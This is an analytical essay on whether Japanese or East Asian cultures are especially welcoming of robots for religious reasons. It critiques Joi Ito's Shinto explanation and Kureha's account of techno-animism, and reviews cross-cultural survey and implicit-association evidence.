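# Cultural essentialism and techno-orientalism in debates about the moral status of robots and AI

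## What is claimed about Eastern cultures and robots, and what do critics object to?

Writers on robots and artificial intelligence often claim that people in Japan, or in East Asia as a whole, accept robots more readily than people in Europe and North America do, and that religion explains the difference. They say Shinto and Buddhism find spirit, or a common nature, in all things, including robots, while Christianity sets human beings apart from the rest of the world and so makes humanlike machines seem out of place. Some also suggest that if a whole civilisation can treat robots as more than tools, then perhaps robots have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake and that people can wrong them, not merely damage them. Critics reply that the claim misreports what people in Japan think and attributes to them a religious past they did not have. They add that it serves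 the Japanese state and the robot industry, and that it would prove nothing about moral status even if it were true.

### Joi Ito's essay

Joi Ito, a Japanese entrepreneur who then directed the MIT Media Lab, made the claim in a *Wired* article, *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (Ito, 2018). He called the Western world "warier of robots" and attributed this to religion and a history of slavery on an industrial scale.

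Ito writes that robots have always been part of the Japanese psyche. Much of his evidence is popular culture. He grew up on *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, an animated series in which humans and machines merge, and mentions that the city of Niiza, north of Tokyo, registered Astro Boy as a resident. Astro Boy, also known as Mighty Atom, is a robot child whom the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka introduced in 1951, too recently to support the claim of "always". Kenji Itō (2010), writing on images of robots in occupied Japan between 1945 and 1952, traces thinking robots like Astro Boy to a mix of Japanese and foreign influences and to the period's high hopes for science, which atomic energy symbolized.

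Ito heard the religious explanation in the late 1980s from a Japanese professor, whose name he later forgot, at a meeting of the Honda Foundation. The professor credited Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, with the country's success in bringing robots into society. In Ito's summary, Shinto holds that humans are not special and that spirits live in rocks, tools, homes and even empty spaces. As an example, the professor showed a picture of a factory robot that wore a cap, had a name and was considered a colleague.

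Ito then quotes Tezuka making the same point. Tezuka says that the Japanese do not distinguish between man and the world around him, and that they accept robots along with insects and rocks. He says they have none of the West's doubts about "pseudohumans", so there is "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance". Ito introduces the remark as a comment on Buddhism, although the quotation does not mention any religion, and he gives no date or place for it. He thus attributes to Buddhism the same attitude that he attributed to Shinto shortly before.

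Tezuka also explained in a 1967 newspaper article that Mighty Atom was really about the misunderstandings and problems that might arise between humans and robots, according to a passage from Frederik Schodt's *The Astro Boy Essays* quoted on the blog New Savanna (2010). In one story, a small robot performs all the stunts for a human actor, who gets the credit while the robot sits locked in a case. An author can believe that his readers accept robots and still write about conflict, because conflict is useful for plots. But a reader who saw only the remark in Ito's essay would not guess that Tezuka had described his most famous work this way.

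Ito's "West" is as uniform as his Japan. It consists of Judeo-Christian monotheists, and the Greeks before them, who think humans are special and find it childish or primitive to treat things as if they had spirits. The professor's example was the Luddites, the nineteenth-century workers who smashed automated looms. Ito himself notes that the looms were eliminating their jobs, which seems enough to explain their hostility, and some Japanese had the same worry when robots reached their own factories. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan debates robot promise of a 'brave new world'* (1982) reported that labour federations were examining what automation would do to lifetime employment. It also reported that Tetsuo Ihara, a Tokyo University professor, wanted a tax on every robot to fund unemployment insurance and pensions for the workers whom robots replaced. The same newspaper's *Ask a robot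 to show you around Japan's Expo '85*, published that autumn (1982), gives practical reasons why suspicion had nonetheless stayed low. Few people were out of work, and robots had arrived when firms had stopped hiring after the 1973 oil crisis and their staff had too much to do. Newspaper reports do not measure attitudes, but these offer an explanation for the robot's cap and name that does not depend on Shinto, which is that workers can more easily be fond of a machine when they expect to keep their jobs.

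Ito draws on the historian Ibram X. Kendi's account of the colonial American debate over whether Christianity would make slaves easier or harder to control. He wonders whether the masters' fear of revolt is "almost uniquely Judeo-Christian" and whether it now feeds the fear of robots. He grants that Japan had what one could call slavery, though never on an industrial scale. He offers no evidence that links the fear of slave revolt to the fear of robots.

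Ito draws his moral lesson from another historian, Yuval Noah Harari. In Ito's retelling, hunter-gatherers saw themselves as part of nature. Herding and farming then introduced the idea that people can own things, which made humans a protected class that felt free to oppress everything outside it. Ito adds that large-scale slavery had the same origin, and that replacing oppressed humans with oppressed machines would preserve the old order. He therefore wants people to start thinking about what rights, if any, robots deserve. He suggests starting with "primitive" belief systems, admits that he is biased as a follower of Shinto, and ends by calling for respect toward all things.

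Ito gives two reasons for treating robots well, and only one of them concerns moral status. When he denies that humans are special, he implies that a robot might have a claim on people in its own right. When he warns that abusing robots prepares children to accept a hierarchical society, he is concerned about harm to humans, and the robot matters only as something to practise on. His best evidence is also hard to reconcile with the cultural contrast. He cites Kate Darling, a researcher at his laboratory, on how strongly people react when someone kicks a robot. In one of her examples, a US military officer called off a test in which a legged robot was clearing mines, because he thought the test was inhumane. If American officers also react this way, the moral argument does not depend on Shinto.

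### The terms of the dispute

Ito recommends a form of animism, which means attributing spirit, life or personhood to things that modern science counts as lifeless or mindless. Shinto, a Japanese religious tradition, honours kami, which are deities, spirits or sacred powers. The sun, a mountain or a tree may have its own kami. A person can honour the kami of one mountain without believing that every household appliance has a spirit, and the phrase "spirits in everything" obscures that distinction.

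Cultural essentialism is the practice of treating a culture as having one fixed inner character that explains what its members think and do. Not every comparison between countries is essentialist. A researcher who finds that more students in Japan than in the United States believe that objects can have souls has only found a difference, which may be small, recent or limited to students. Explaining that difference by "the Japanese psyche" is essentialist, and it is circular when the only evidence for such a psyche is attitudes of the same kind. *Humanoid Robots, and the Culture and History of the Japanese People* (2011), by the roboticist Atsuo Takanishi, relies heavily on this kind of explanation. Its section headings refer to a historically peaceful nation, a "unique religious view" and "the Japanese use of the brain".

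Critics also connect the claim with Orientalism. The literary scholar Edward Said gave the word its present meaning in a 1978 book, using it for Western representations that make "the East" a single Other, opposite to the West. He wrote mainly about European and American images of the Middle East, and argued that scholars and novelists who described the Orient as irrational and backward had helped to justify ruling it. Techno-orientalism is a form of Orientalism that depicts Asia as futuristic and machine-like rather than backward.

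In his essay, Ito reverses the usual judgment by attributing wisdom to Japan and guilt to the West. But he still treats each as a uniform culture with a single way of thinking, defined by what the other lacks. A Japanese author can do this as easily as a Western one, and the objection applies whichever side is praised.

### An observation, an explanation and an evaluation

The philosopher Makoto Kureha of Yamaguchi University criticises the techno-animism thesis in detail in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots") (Kureha 2021). Techno-animism means recognising a soul in artefacts, including robots, and seeking friendly relations with them. The thesis is that this attitude is distinctively Japanese, comes from old religion and suits a future with robots. Kureha wrote the paper partly because the philosopher David Gunkel had used Japan to argue against the rule that robots are only tools. He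 was also puzzled, he told a symposium in slides with the same title (Kureha 2022), that people kept repeating the thesis after researchers who study how people interact with robots had cast doubt on its main premise.

Kureha divides the thesis into three parts. The observation is that Japanese people, unlike Westerners, take an animistic and friendly attitude to artefacts. The explanation is that this difference comes from traditional views of nature and animals, especially religious ones. The evaluation is that the Japanese view of artefacts is better suited to future society. Authors often make all three claims without separating them. Kureha quotes a 2018 book by the roboticist Nakajima, who writes that many Japanese regard robots as companions, that this comes naturally to people who thank the gods of mountains, rivers and trees, and that Japan is therefore well suited to robots on the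 general market. Nakajima adds that belief in a single God is said to make it hard for Westerners to accept building anything that surpasses humans.

Dividing the claim into parts is useful because each part can fail separately. People in Japan might be friendlier to robots because of secure jobs or good comic books rather than religion. Or religion might explain their attitude, but the attitude might be a nuisance in practice. Someone might even concede that both the observation and the explanation are false and still recommend techno-animism for its benefits, so Kureha examines the evaluation on its own. He likens it to what the philosopher Masahiro Morioka called eco-nationalism, the belief that spreading the culture and values of one's own nation will solve environmental problems. The evaluation similarly treats national tradition as the solution to the problems of living with machines.

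Kureha rejects the thesis, but not all of it. The surveys he reviews give some support to the claim that Japanese respondents are more willing to say that objects have souls, but they don't support the claim that Japanese people are especially friendly toward robots. He considers the religious explanation inadequate and cultural-essentialist, and leaves open how the belief in souls arose. He also argues that nobody has shown what the benefits of a "Japanese" view of robots are, and that praising it can draw attention away from problems with robots in Japan.

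None of the three parts is a claim about moral status. Calling an attitude suitable for a society full of robots means that it is good for that society, and it might be just as good if it were only a polite fiction. The conclusion that people can wrong a robot requires a further premise linking how people regard a thing to what they owe it, which Ito does not supply.

### Four ambiguities

Kureha also objects that the defenders' thesis is too vague to test, because they do not say who "the Japanese" are. Hokkaido and Okinawa belong to Japan today, but their peoples developed different cultures in the past, and many foreigners live in the country. If religion causes techno-animism, it is far from obvious that it does so in all these people. Kureha settles for provisionally comparing Japan with Britain, France, Germany and the United States, because the defenders at least agree that techno-animism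 is typical of Japan and absent from the other four countries.

The word "soul" is no clearer. Philosophers have often used it for something that combines mind and life. Psychologists speak of animism when a person, typically a child, sees life in lifeless things, and in religious contexts a soul can be close to a god. Defenders of the idea also differ in what they mean. Tadao Umesao, an early proponent, spoke of gods who come to live in buildings, machines and tools, whereas the anthropologist Takuji Okuno stresses life and mind and writes of people who see living creatures in robots. Followers of either could answer yes to a questionnaire that asks whether things have souls, and their answers would not show which view they held. The difference matters greatly for moral status, because a creature with a mind may suffer, which is a familiar reason for sparing it, whereas a god may call for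 offerings or caution even if nobody supposes that it feels pain.

Another objection is that techno-animism may not be modern. Umesao, Okuno and the anthropologist Naho Kitano all treat the idea of souls in artefacts as a modern extension of an older feeling for plants, animals and natural forces. But Japanese folklore has long included the *tsukumogami*, tools that acquire a soul after many years of use and turn into gods or monsters. Kureha traces these stories back at least to a tale of the Muromachi period (fourteenth to sixteenth centuries), with forerunners in an even older collection. If these tools count, techno-animism is not a modern product, and its defenders would have to explain how an old tool with a soul relates to a new robot. Kureha suspects that they overlooked the tools because they were so attached to a story about living in harmony with nature.

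Finally, Kureha asks why crediting a thing with a soul should mean being kind to it. Okuno and others assume that the two go together but do not explain why. Kureha gives the example of a person who hits a television in anger because the picture is bad. That person is treating the television as a living thing, at least in unreflective behaviour, but is also being violent to it. The animistic attitude (crediting an artefact with a soul, mind or life) can therefore occur without the friendly attitude (behaving kindly or warmly towards it). The reverse is also possible, as when an owner pats a vacuum cleaner fondly without believing that it has an inner life. The *tsukumogami* do not always get on with people, and some bring curses. Kureha also cites a 2016 study by Nomura and colleagues of children who abused a robot. The children saw it as something like a human being rather than a mere machine,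 but still mistreated it out of curiosity, for fun or because someone had told them to.

This objection is probably the most damaging of the four, because it applies to the moral argument as well as the empirical one. Ito argues as if belief in spirits in tools leads to quiet acceptance, and acceptance to respect, but a person can believe in the spirits and feel only fear.

### From Japan to "the East"

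The region the thesis covers depends on which religion its author cites. Kitano stresses Shinto, which is Japanese, and so she contrasts Japan with the West. Okuno stresses Buddhism, which is not confined to Japan, and contrasts East Asia with Western Europe. In his account, Christianity taught modern Western Europeans to rank humans above other creatures and machines, while East Asians once talked with the animals and plants around them and now have similar relations with cars, phones and robots. Other authors cite both religions. Matsuzaki (2010) writes of the "egalitarian traditions" of Buddhist and Shinto thought and contrasts Japan with a Europe where people often see humanoid robots as a threat to a human-centred order. A contributor to the magazine Philosophy Now describes Japanese society as founded on the same two religions and associates the West with Frankenstein's monster.

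The Buddhist version of the argument usually rests on buddha-nature, roughly the potential for awakening. Its best-known representative is the roboticist Masahiro Mori. In *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, Schodt (2020) recalls meeting Mori in 1986, when he found the combination of robots and Buddhism novel, and explains the teaching that buddha-nature is in all things, not just sentient beings. A contributor to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle argues that if rocks, rivers, dogs and bacteria have buddha-nature, then machines and robots must have it too. This is a fair inference from the doctrine, but ordinary Buddhists may never have drawn it. It also gives robots no higher moral status than rocks, so any special duty to robots would need another basis.

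The broadest version of the claim is about "Eastern holism". Oxford Political Review's *Robot Dialectics* (2019) attributes to Japan a "spiritual holism that is all-inclusive", which it infers from the Japanese word for "man" and from an aesthetic concept, the pathos of impermanent things. It then quotes Ito, as director of the MIT Media Lab, on spirits in rocks and tools. In Ito's essay, that line directly follows his report of the forgotten professor's argument, and he gives no other source for it. *Robot Dialectics* thus presents a remark from a 1980s meeting as a laboratory director's testimony about a whole moral system.

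Ito also groups Native Americans and hunter-gatherers in general with Japan, contrasting peoples who live within nature with peoples who own it. He concedes that Japan farmed and then industrialised. On Harari's account, it should therefore have acquired the same idea of human dominion. Ito answers that Shinto and Buddhism preserved an older sensibility, but that is the claim in dispute.

South Korea complicates any claim about the East as a whole. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021) includes Victoria Heath's summary of work by the researcher Danit Gal, who placed South Korea, China and Japan on a scale from seeing robots as tools to seeing them as partners. Gal put South Korea in the tool range because its policies and ethical guidelines clearly place humans above machines. Korean television dramas, however, often cast robots as family members,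 friends and lovers. Neither source settles what Koreans believe about robots, since officials write the guidelines and the dramas are made to entertain. Still, anyone who attributes Eastern attitudes toward robots to Buddhism has to account for Korea, where Buddhism also has a long history, and attributing them to Shinto instead would limit the claim to Japan.

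## Are people in Japan more welcoming of robots than people elsewhere?

Researchers have compared attitudes to robots in Japan and other countries since the early 2000s, but they have not consistently found that people in Japan like or accept robots more. The results depend on which country they compare with Japan, what kind of robot they ask about and how they ask. However, students in Japan are more likely than students in Britain, Ireland or the United States to say that objects can have souls.

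Being welcoming can mean believing that robots have a soul or mind, liking them or accepting their presence, or believing that people can wrong them. A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. Someone who thinks it wrong to torment a rat, for example, may still not want rats in the house. Most of the surveys measure liking or acceptance, and a few cover beliefs about souls. The most widely used questionnaire measures how nervous or relaxed people would feel around robots, but not what they think they owe to a robot.

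### Souls in things

The best evidence for a distinctively Japanese attitude comes from two surveys of religious belief that Kureha reviews. Yamagata (1999) found that people in Japan were more likely than high-school and university students in Britain and Ireland to say that both living and lifeless things have life or a spirit. Takahashi (2020) found that significantly more students in Japan than in the United States agreed that a soul can dwell in a thing. Kureha takes these results as partial support for the techno-animism thesis, but only as it applies to people's considered judgments.

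The support is limited, because neither question mentioned robots. Kureha reasonably assumes that "things" included artefacts, but a student who said yes may have been thinking of a grandmother's doll or an old tree. Takahashi asked only whether a soul can dwell in a thing, not whether one does.

People everywhere also respond to some lifeless things as if they were alive, whatever they say about souls. Kureha cites Heider and Simmel's 1944 experiment, in which viewers saw moving geometric shapes as living creatures, and Reeves and Nass's 1996 finding that people treat computers as social partners. He warns against reading too much into such reactions, which are mostly automatic. Viewers who see a moving triangle as alive do not try to look after it. Some artefacts, such as the Tamagotchi toy, do make people feel obliged to look after them, but Kureha says it is unknown whether cultures differ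 in this.

*A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations* describes more such cases. Kate Darling and Hannes Gassert gave several groups of people a Pleo, a robot dinosaur that cries and struggles when someone holds it upside down. After an hour of play, they asked the participants to attack it with an axe. Everyone refused, and nobody would destroy another group's Pleo to save their own. One person struck a Pleo, after long hesitation, only when Darling threatened to have all of them smashed. Soldiers have held funerals with a gun salute for Packbot, a bomb-disposal robot that does not move by itself. Children called Sony's robot dog Aibo "he" and ascribed mental states to it, although most of them considered it inanimate.

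The paper nevertheless accepts that such attitudes are relatively common in Japan, and cites the prevalence of Shinto as one reason. It also discusses the philosopher Maciej Musiał, who attributes the same behaviour in Western countries to a recent growth of magical thinking. The experiments it describes do not compare countries, so they cannot show that Japan needs a separate explanation. If people in both places hesitate to hurt a robot that whimpers, the whimpering alone may explain their hesitation.

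### Liking robots: the early questionnaires

Much of the evidence on how much people like robots comes from the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with fourteen statements, and higher scores mean a more negative attitude. The statements cover interaction with robots, robots' influence on society, and emotions in dealing with robots. One statement is "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions".

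In *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, an early comparison of Chinese, Dutch and Japanese respondents, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) reported that, contrary to the stereotype, the Japanese were significantly more concerned about the effect of robots on society. The team then extended the survey to 467 people in seven countries, about half from universities and the rest from online communities of Aibo fans. In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) concluded that Americans had the most positive attitude, Mexicans had the most negative, and the Japanese were less positive than people assumed, although the average scores are more complicated than this summary suggests.

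| Country | Respondents | Share from Aibo communities | Interaction | Social influence | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
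| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

The Japanese were among the least negative on interaction. Their score did not differ significantly from the American one and was significantly better than the German and Chinese scores. The gap with China is evidence against attributing friendliness towards robots to East Asia as a whole. On social influence, the Japanese average was the third lowest of the seven and significantly lower than the German one. Bartneck and colleagues still wrote in their discussion that the Japanese were concerned about the social impact of robots, which fits their 2005 result better than this one. The Japanese were the most negative group only on emotions, followed by the Americans. The only significant difference between two countries on that measure was between Japan and Germany.

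The country averages also partly reflect the share of Aibo fans in each sample, although the statistical model accounted for community membership. Fans were less negative than other respondents, and they made up nearly two thirds of the American sample but less than a quarter of the Mexican one. In the version on Bartneck's website, a table that splits each country by community is inconsistent with the country averages. It gives the two Japanese groups interaction scores of 3.23 and 2.07, but the average for Japan is listed as 1.75, which is lower than both, so at least one table contains an error.

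The survey therefore does not support the belief that the Japanese love robots more than anyone else does, but it does not show that they dislike robots either. Bartneck and colleagues mention hypotheses about Buddhism, Confucianism and Christianity in their introduction, but they classified respondents by nationality, did not measure religion, and admitted that the differences were hard to explain.

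Nomura and colleagues (2008) surveyed university students in Japan, South Korea and the United States about the functions, tasks and images they associated with robots. According to Kureha's summary, the Korean and American students had both positive and negative images of robots, while the Japanese students had no very strong image of either kind. This would be surprising if people in Japan were especially fond of robots, and South Korea again differs from Japan.

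### The implicit association test

Questionnaires record what people are willing to say. A respondent in Japan who has often heard that the country is friendly to robots may repeat this on a form, but still be uneasy when a robot turns over a grandmother in her hospital bed. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) gave this example in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* They tried to address this problem by combining a questionnaire with the implicit association test, which infers how strongly people associate two ideas from how fast they sort pictures and words.

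A participant first presses one key for silhouettes of robots and another for silhouettes of humans, then uses the same keys to sort pleasant from unpleasant words. The next block mixes the two tasks, so one key might stand for both "human" and "pleasant" and the other for both "robot" and "unpleasant". The participant then practises with the keys for robots and humans swapped, and finally repeats the mixed task with the new pairing. Someone who associates humans with pleasant things should be faster when the two share a key. The score, called D, is the difference between the average response times in the two mixed tasks, divided by the standard deviation of the response times. A score of zero means no preference. MacDorman and colleagues also ran a version with silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects in place of the words.

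The participants were 479 academic staff at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University, recruited by email from a random sample. The study used staff because student lists are confidential in Japan. Only about one in twenty of the Japanese participants was a woman, so the useful comparison is between men. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), the Japanese men averaged −1.76 and the American men −2.23. On a scale of warmth toward robots from −5 to +5, the Japanese averaged 0.94 and the Americans 0.42. The Japanese were slightly more favourable, but both groups clearly preferred people. The Japanese also had much more experience of robots, which included anything from reading about them to building them.

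The national difference disappeared on the test with pleasant words, where men in both countries had the same average score, a moderate preference for humans. On the weapons test, both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans, but the Americans did so more strongly (0.23 against 0.15 for men). This difference is modest evidence for the stereotype. Kureha summarises the study as finding no difference between the countries on the implicit measures, but that is true only of the test with pleasant words.

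The scores are harder to interpret. MacDorman and colleagues warn that people can pick up associations from their surroundings without sharing the opinions behind them. They cite research on heavy drinkers, who showed negative associations with alcohol on the standard test but positive ones on a version designed to capture personal preferences. American participants may similarly have linked robots with weapons because more American money went into military robots. The test also compares robots with humans, so a low score for robots may reflect a high regard for people.

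Participants may have had different machines in mind in the two parts of the study. The test showed silhouettes of humanoid robots, whereas the questionnaire used only the word "robots", and several participants said they had first thought of the programmable equipment in their laboratories. People unfamiliar with robots felt warmer toward them than people who knew them, perhaps because they pictured characters from films.

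Social pressure may also help explain the gap between what participants said about robots and what they associated with them. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that some participants wanted to seem more favourable to robots than they were. Kureha tentatively proposes that Japanese society may exert more pressure to be positive about robots. The results of the test with pleasant words are compatible with that idea. But MacDorman and colleagues found a larger gap in the United States than in Japan, the opposite of what they had expected.

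The paper's introduction discusses Shinto, Buddhism and neo-Confucianism at length, and its conclusion asserts that things on the border between human and nonhuman do not challenge a Japanese person's sense of identity as they do in the West. However, no question or test measured religious belief or this sense of identity. The closest thing to evidence is a remark about earlier interviews with Japanese researchers. They often cited Shinto animism as a reason why Japan accepts robots, but none admitted to believing in it themselves. Their own view of robot consciousness seemed closer to functionalism, the position that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. An unspoken belief might still influence people, but on this evidence the researchers were repeating a theory about other Japanese people rather than describing their own beliefs.

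Barthelmess and Furbach's *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) defends the thesis in a way that would protect it from almost any survey. It repeats the Shinto explanation and adds that nothing in Eastern religion forbids people to create life. It then reports that MacDorman's study "unfortunately" could not prove any differences, and suggests that the choice of highly educated participants may be to blame. The objection to the sample is fair, but the essay offers no other data, and the same objection would apply if the professors in Osaka had strongly favored robots.

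Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, used the same combination of methods with Japanese and Dutch participants, 320 of whom completed both parts in two online experiments. They conclude that the Japanese had a more positive attitude on the questionnaire but not on the implicit test. The evidence for the questionnaire difference is weak. In the younger sample, the Japanese total was 38.0 and the Dutch total 43.6, where a lower score is more positive. After adjustment for age and education, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the older sample, the totals were nearly identical (36.3 and 36.1). The clearer differences concerned emotions in one experiment and interaction in the other.

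On the implicit test, Dutch and Japanese participants both slightly preferred humans, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Dutch participants who answered the questionnaire more negatively also had a stronger implicit preference for humans, but the two measures were unrelated among Japanese participants. The instruments may therefore measure different things in the two countries, which makes it risky to compare averages directly.

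Diana and colleagues mention Shinto as a popular explanation but did not measure it. They favour exposure to robots, which might make the Japanese less worried because people who see many robots get used to them. Bartneck and colleagues had also proposed exposure, but to explain why the Japanese were more worried in the earlier studies, since people who see many robots know their faults. Both effects are plausible, but because exposure could explain either result, neither result supports it until someone measures how much exposure each respondent has had.

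### Robots that look human

The case for a cultural difference is stronger if it is limited to humanlike robots. Kureha reports that *Cultural Differences in Perception and Attitude towards Robots* (Haring, Mougenot and colleagues, 2014) found Japanese and European students equally positive about robots in general, but that the Japanese students had a stronger preference for humanoid ones. *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK* (Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn) found in an online survey that British people were more negative than Japanese people about humanoid robots, though young British respondents had higher expectations of them.

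Kureha grants that Christianity may be one reason for the European dislike. But he points out that techno-animism is supposed to be an attitude to artefacts in general. If it attributes spirits even to tools and telephones, it is unclear why the Japanese should stand out only when the robot has a face. A religious objection in Europe to copying the human form would explain the pattern more directly, by accounting for European dislike rather than Japanese acceptance.

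The United States does not fit that account well. Kamide and Arai (2017) asked people in Japan and the United States online how comfortable they felt with humanoid robots. According to Kureha, the Americans rated the robots as more comfortable to be with, easier to control and more capable than the Japanese did. Americans are no less Christian than the British, so Christianity alone cannot explain both results.

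Even the comparison with Britain depends on how researchers ask. For *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn, Nomura and colleagues asked 335 people in Britain and Japan open questions about how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread and what tasks they wanted them to do. This time the British were less negative overall than the Japanese, but they did not want robots to do work that calls for qualities they saw as human, such as empathy, caring or independent decisions. People can be fairly relaxed about robots and still want to limit what they do, so the ranking of the two countries will depend on which attitude a questionnaire emphasises.

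Experiments with an actual robot give mixed results too. In one, which *Phys.org* reported under the headline *When it comes to robots, Australians are more trusting than Japanese* (2014), participants in the two countries carried out tasks with a humanlike robot. The researchers said their findings contradicted the stereotype that Westerners reject robots and Japanese people accept them. Yet the Australians rated the robot as significantly less safe than the Japanese did, both before and after the tasks, though people in both countries thought it safer afterward. In a diploma thesis, *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, Kanya (2024) compared Japanese and Austrian participants and found the Japanese more uneasy about the robot she showed them. She concluded that her results did not confirm Japan's reputation as the more robot-friendly country.

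Japanese people's greater liking for humanoid robots is the difference in acceptance most likely to be real, at least in comparison with parts of Europe. But the surveys do not show that it extends to all kinds of robots, and Americans may be more accepting than Japanese people.

### Seeing a mind and being kind

If believing that robots have minds made people treat them well, the Japanese readiness to see souls in things would matter a good deal, even if Japanese people liked robots no more than others do. Darling has suggested that encouraging people to think of robots as humanlike might help to prevent their abuse. She has in mind cases like that of hitchBOT, a robot that a Canadian team built to hitchhike across the United States. In 2015, someone in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms. Nobody established the motive, so we don't know whether the attacker saw it as only a machine.

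Kureha answers this suggestion with Nomura and colleagues' study of the children who mistreated a robot even though they saw it as humanlike. The study shows that attributing a mind to a robot is not enough to prevent abuse. Some kinds of cruelty may even depend on seeing the robot this way, since teasing is little fun if the victim does not seem to notice. But the study does not show that attributing a mind to a robot makes abuse more likely, because that would require a comparison with children who saw only a machine.

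The Pleo experiment points in the other direction, since its participants were very reluctant to harm a robot that behaved as though it could suffer. But they had spent an hour playing with the robot, a dinosaur with a charming, babyish body. Their restraint may have come from affection, dislike of violence or a wish not to look cruel in front of the group. Only some of these motives involve thinking that Pleo itself would be wronged, and the experiment cannot separate them. The word "abuse" has the same difficulty. Kureha uses it because the research literature does, but notes that existing robots presumably feel no pain and that some people would dispute the term.

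### What country averages can show

The country averages in these studies come mostly from students, university staff, Aibo enthusiasts and people who take part in online research. Bartneck and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably missed people without computer experience, and that the elderly might think differently. The Dutch–Japanese study excluded 210 of the 389 people recruited in Japan and 60 of the 280 recruited in the Netherlands because their data were incomplete. If people who gave complete data were more interested in robots than those who didn't, the two groups were no longer comparable. Such a bias could easily be as large as the national differences the studies report.

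Translation adds another source of error. Bartneck's team translated the robot scale from Japanese into six languages, then translated it back to check the wording. This check can show that the sentences correspond, but not that people in different countries think of the same machine when they read "robot". The statements about emotions, on which Japanese respondents looked most negative in 2007, were also the least consistent part of the scale. Their measure of internal agreement was 0.60, below the 0.70 that many researchers want before they combine answers into one score.

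People within a country also differ much more than the national averages do, which phrases such as "the Japanese attitude to robots" obscure. In the seven-country survey, the Japanese and American averages on interaction were about a quarter of a point apart. The standard deviation, the typical distance of an individual from the average, was nearly three quarters of a point in Japan and half a point in the United States. Many Japanese respondents must therefore have been more negative than the average American, and many less negative.

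Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, paid more attention to variation within a country. They surveyed Chinese, European American and African American respondents about their ideal AI. The Chinese cared less about controlling it and more about feeling connected to it than the European Americans did, and the African Americans resembled both groups. The researchers attribute these differences to whether people see the self as independent of other people and the environment or as bound up with them, and they stress that such ideas change over time and vary between regions of China. Their introduction illustrates East Asian attitudes with a Japanese film and a Japanese roboticist's remark about seeing a deity inside an object, but they surveyed no one from Japan. The Chinese results cannot be assumed to apply to Japan, especially as Bartneck and colleagues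 found a significant difference between the two countries.

Even a sound average does not show why people hold the attitudes they do. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019), in *Global AI Ethics*, a review of more than 800 works of social science, warn against what the anthropologist Arthur Kleinman calls the "trait list" approach, which treats a culture as a set of fixed beliefs. They describe a Mexican immigrant, a low-paid bus driver, who did not bring his HIV-positive son to the clinic because he could not afford to miss work. The doctor, in California, wondered what cultural beliefs kept him away. Attitudes to robots may also have ordinary causes, such as job security, the kinds of robots on sale or newspaper coverage. What people say about robots in general may also not predict what they want at home. Hagerty and Rubinov note that most families in Japan are unwilling to use robots to care for elderly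 relatives.

To test the religious explanation, researchers would have to measure religion and attitudes to robots in the same people. Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn's survey included questions about commitment to religion, but commitment is a poor measure of animism because a person can feel that an old needle deserves respect without being committed to any religion. A better test would compare people in Japan who believe that things can have souls with people in Japan who do not. If the believers were no fonder of robots, belief in souls would be unlikely to explain any greater fondness for robots in Japan than in Germany.

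## Is the attitude an old religious inheritance?

The surveys that found a greater readiness in Japan to see souls in objects do not show where this idea came from. Defenders of the techno-animism thesis trace it to Shinto, Buddhism or a folk belief older than either. Historical evidence supports only a small part of that account. People in medieval Japan told stories about tools with spirits, but in these stories the tools were often dangerous. The theory that an ancient fellowship with nature now extends to machines is much more recent, and Kureha found no version of it from before 1973.

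### The idea since 1973

That year the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave the keynote lecture at an international congress of industrial designers in Kyoto. According to Kureha, he opened by saying that animism, which scholars had regarded as a primitive form of religion, was still alive in Japan. It had survived, he said, even though development and urban growth were destroying the plants and animals in which the gods had lived, because the gods had also begun to live in everything in the city, including buildings, machines and tools. As evidence, he noted that at New Year people hung sacred straw ropes on their cars and bicycles and offered rice cakes to their telephones and televisions. *Industrial Art News*, a Japanese design journal, published a summary of the lecture in July 1974.

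These customs are hard to interpret. A driver who ties a straw rope to a car may be honouring a god who lives in it, asking a god who lives elsewhere to prevent accidents, or doing what the neighbours do. The earliest known version of techno-animism is Umesao's, but he was not simply flattering his country. He later criticised popular writing on Japanese culture for always stressing its uniqueness, which makes him a slightly odd source for the idea.

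Kureha could not establish whether Umesao influenced Takuji Okuno, who popularised the word "techno-animism". The earliest use that Kureha found is in Okuno's 1983 essay "An Introduction to Techno-Animism", and Okuno developed the idea in a 2002 book. In the book, he argues that villagers once saw souls in plants and animals, and cites the proverb that even a one-inch insect has a half-inch soul. He adds that people see souls in machines now that they have lost that natural world. But speakers generally use the proverb to mean that even the weak have their pride, so it is poor evidence of what villagers believed about insects.

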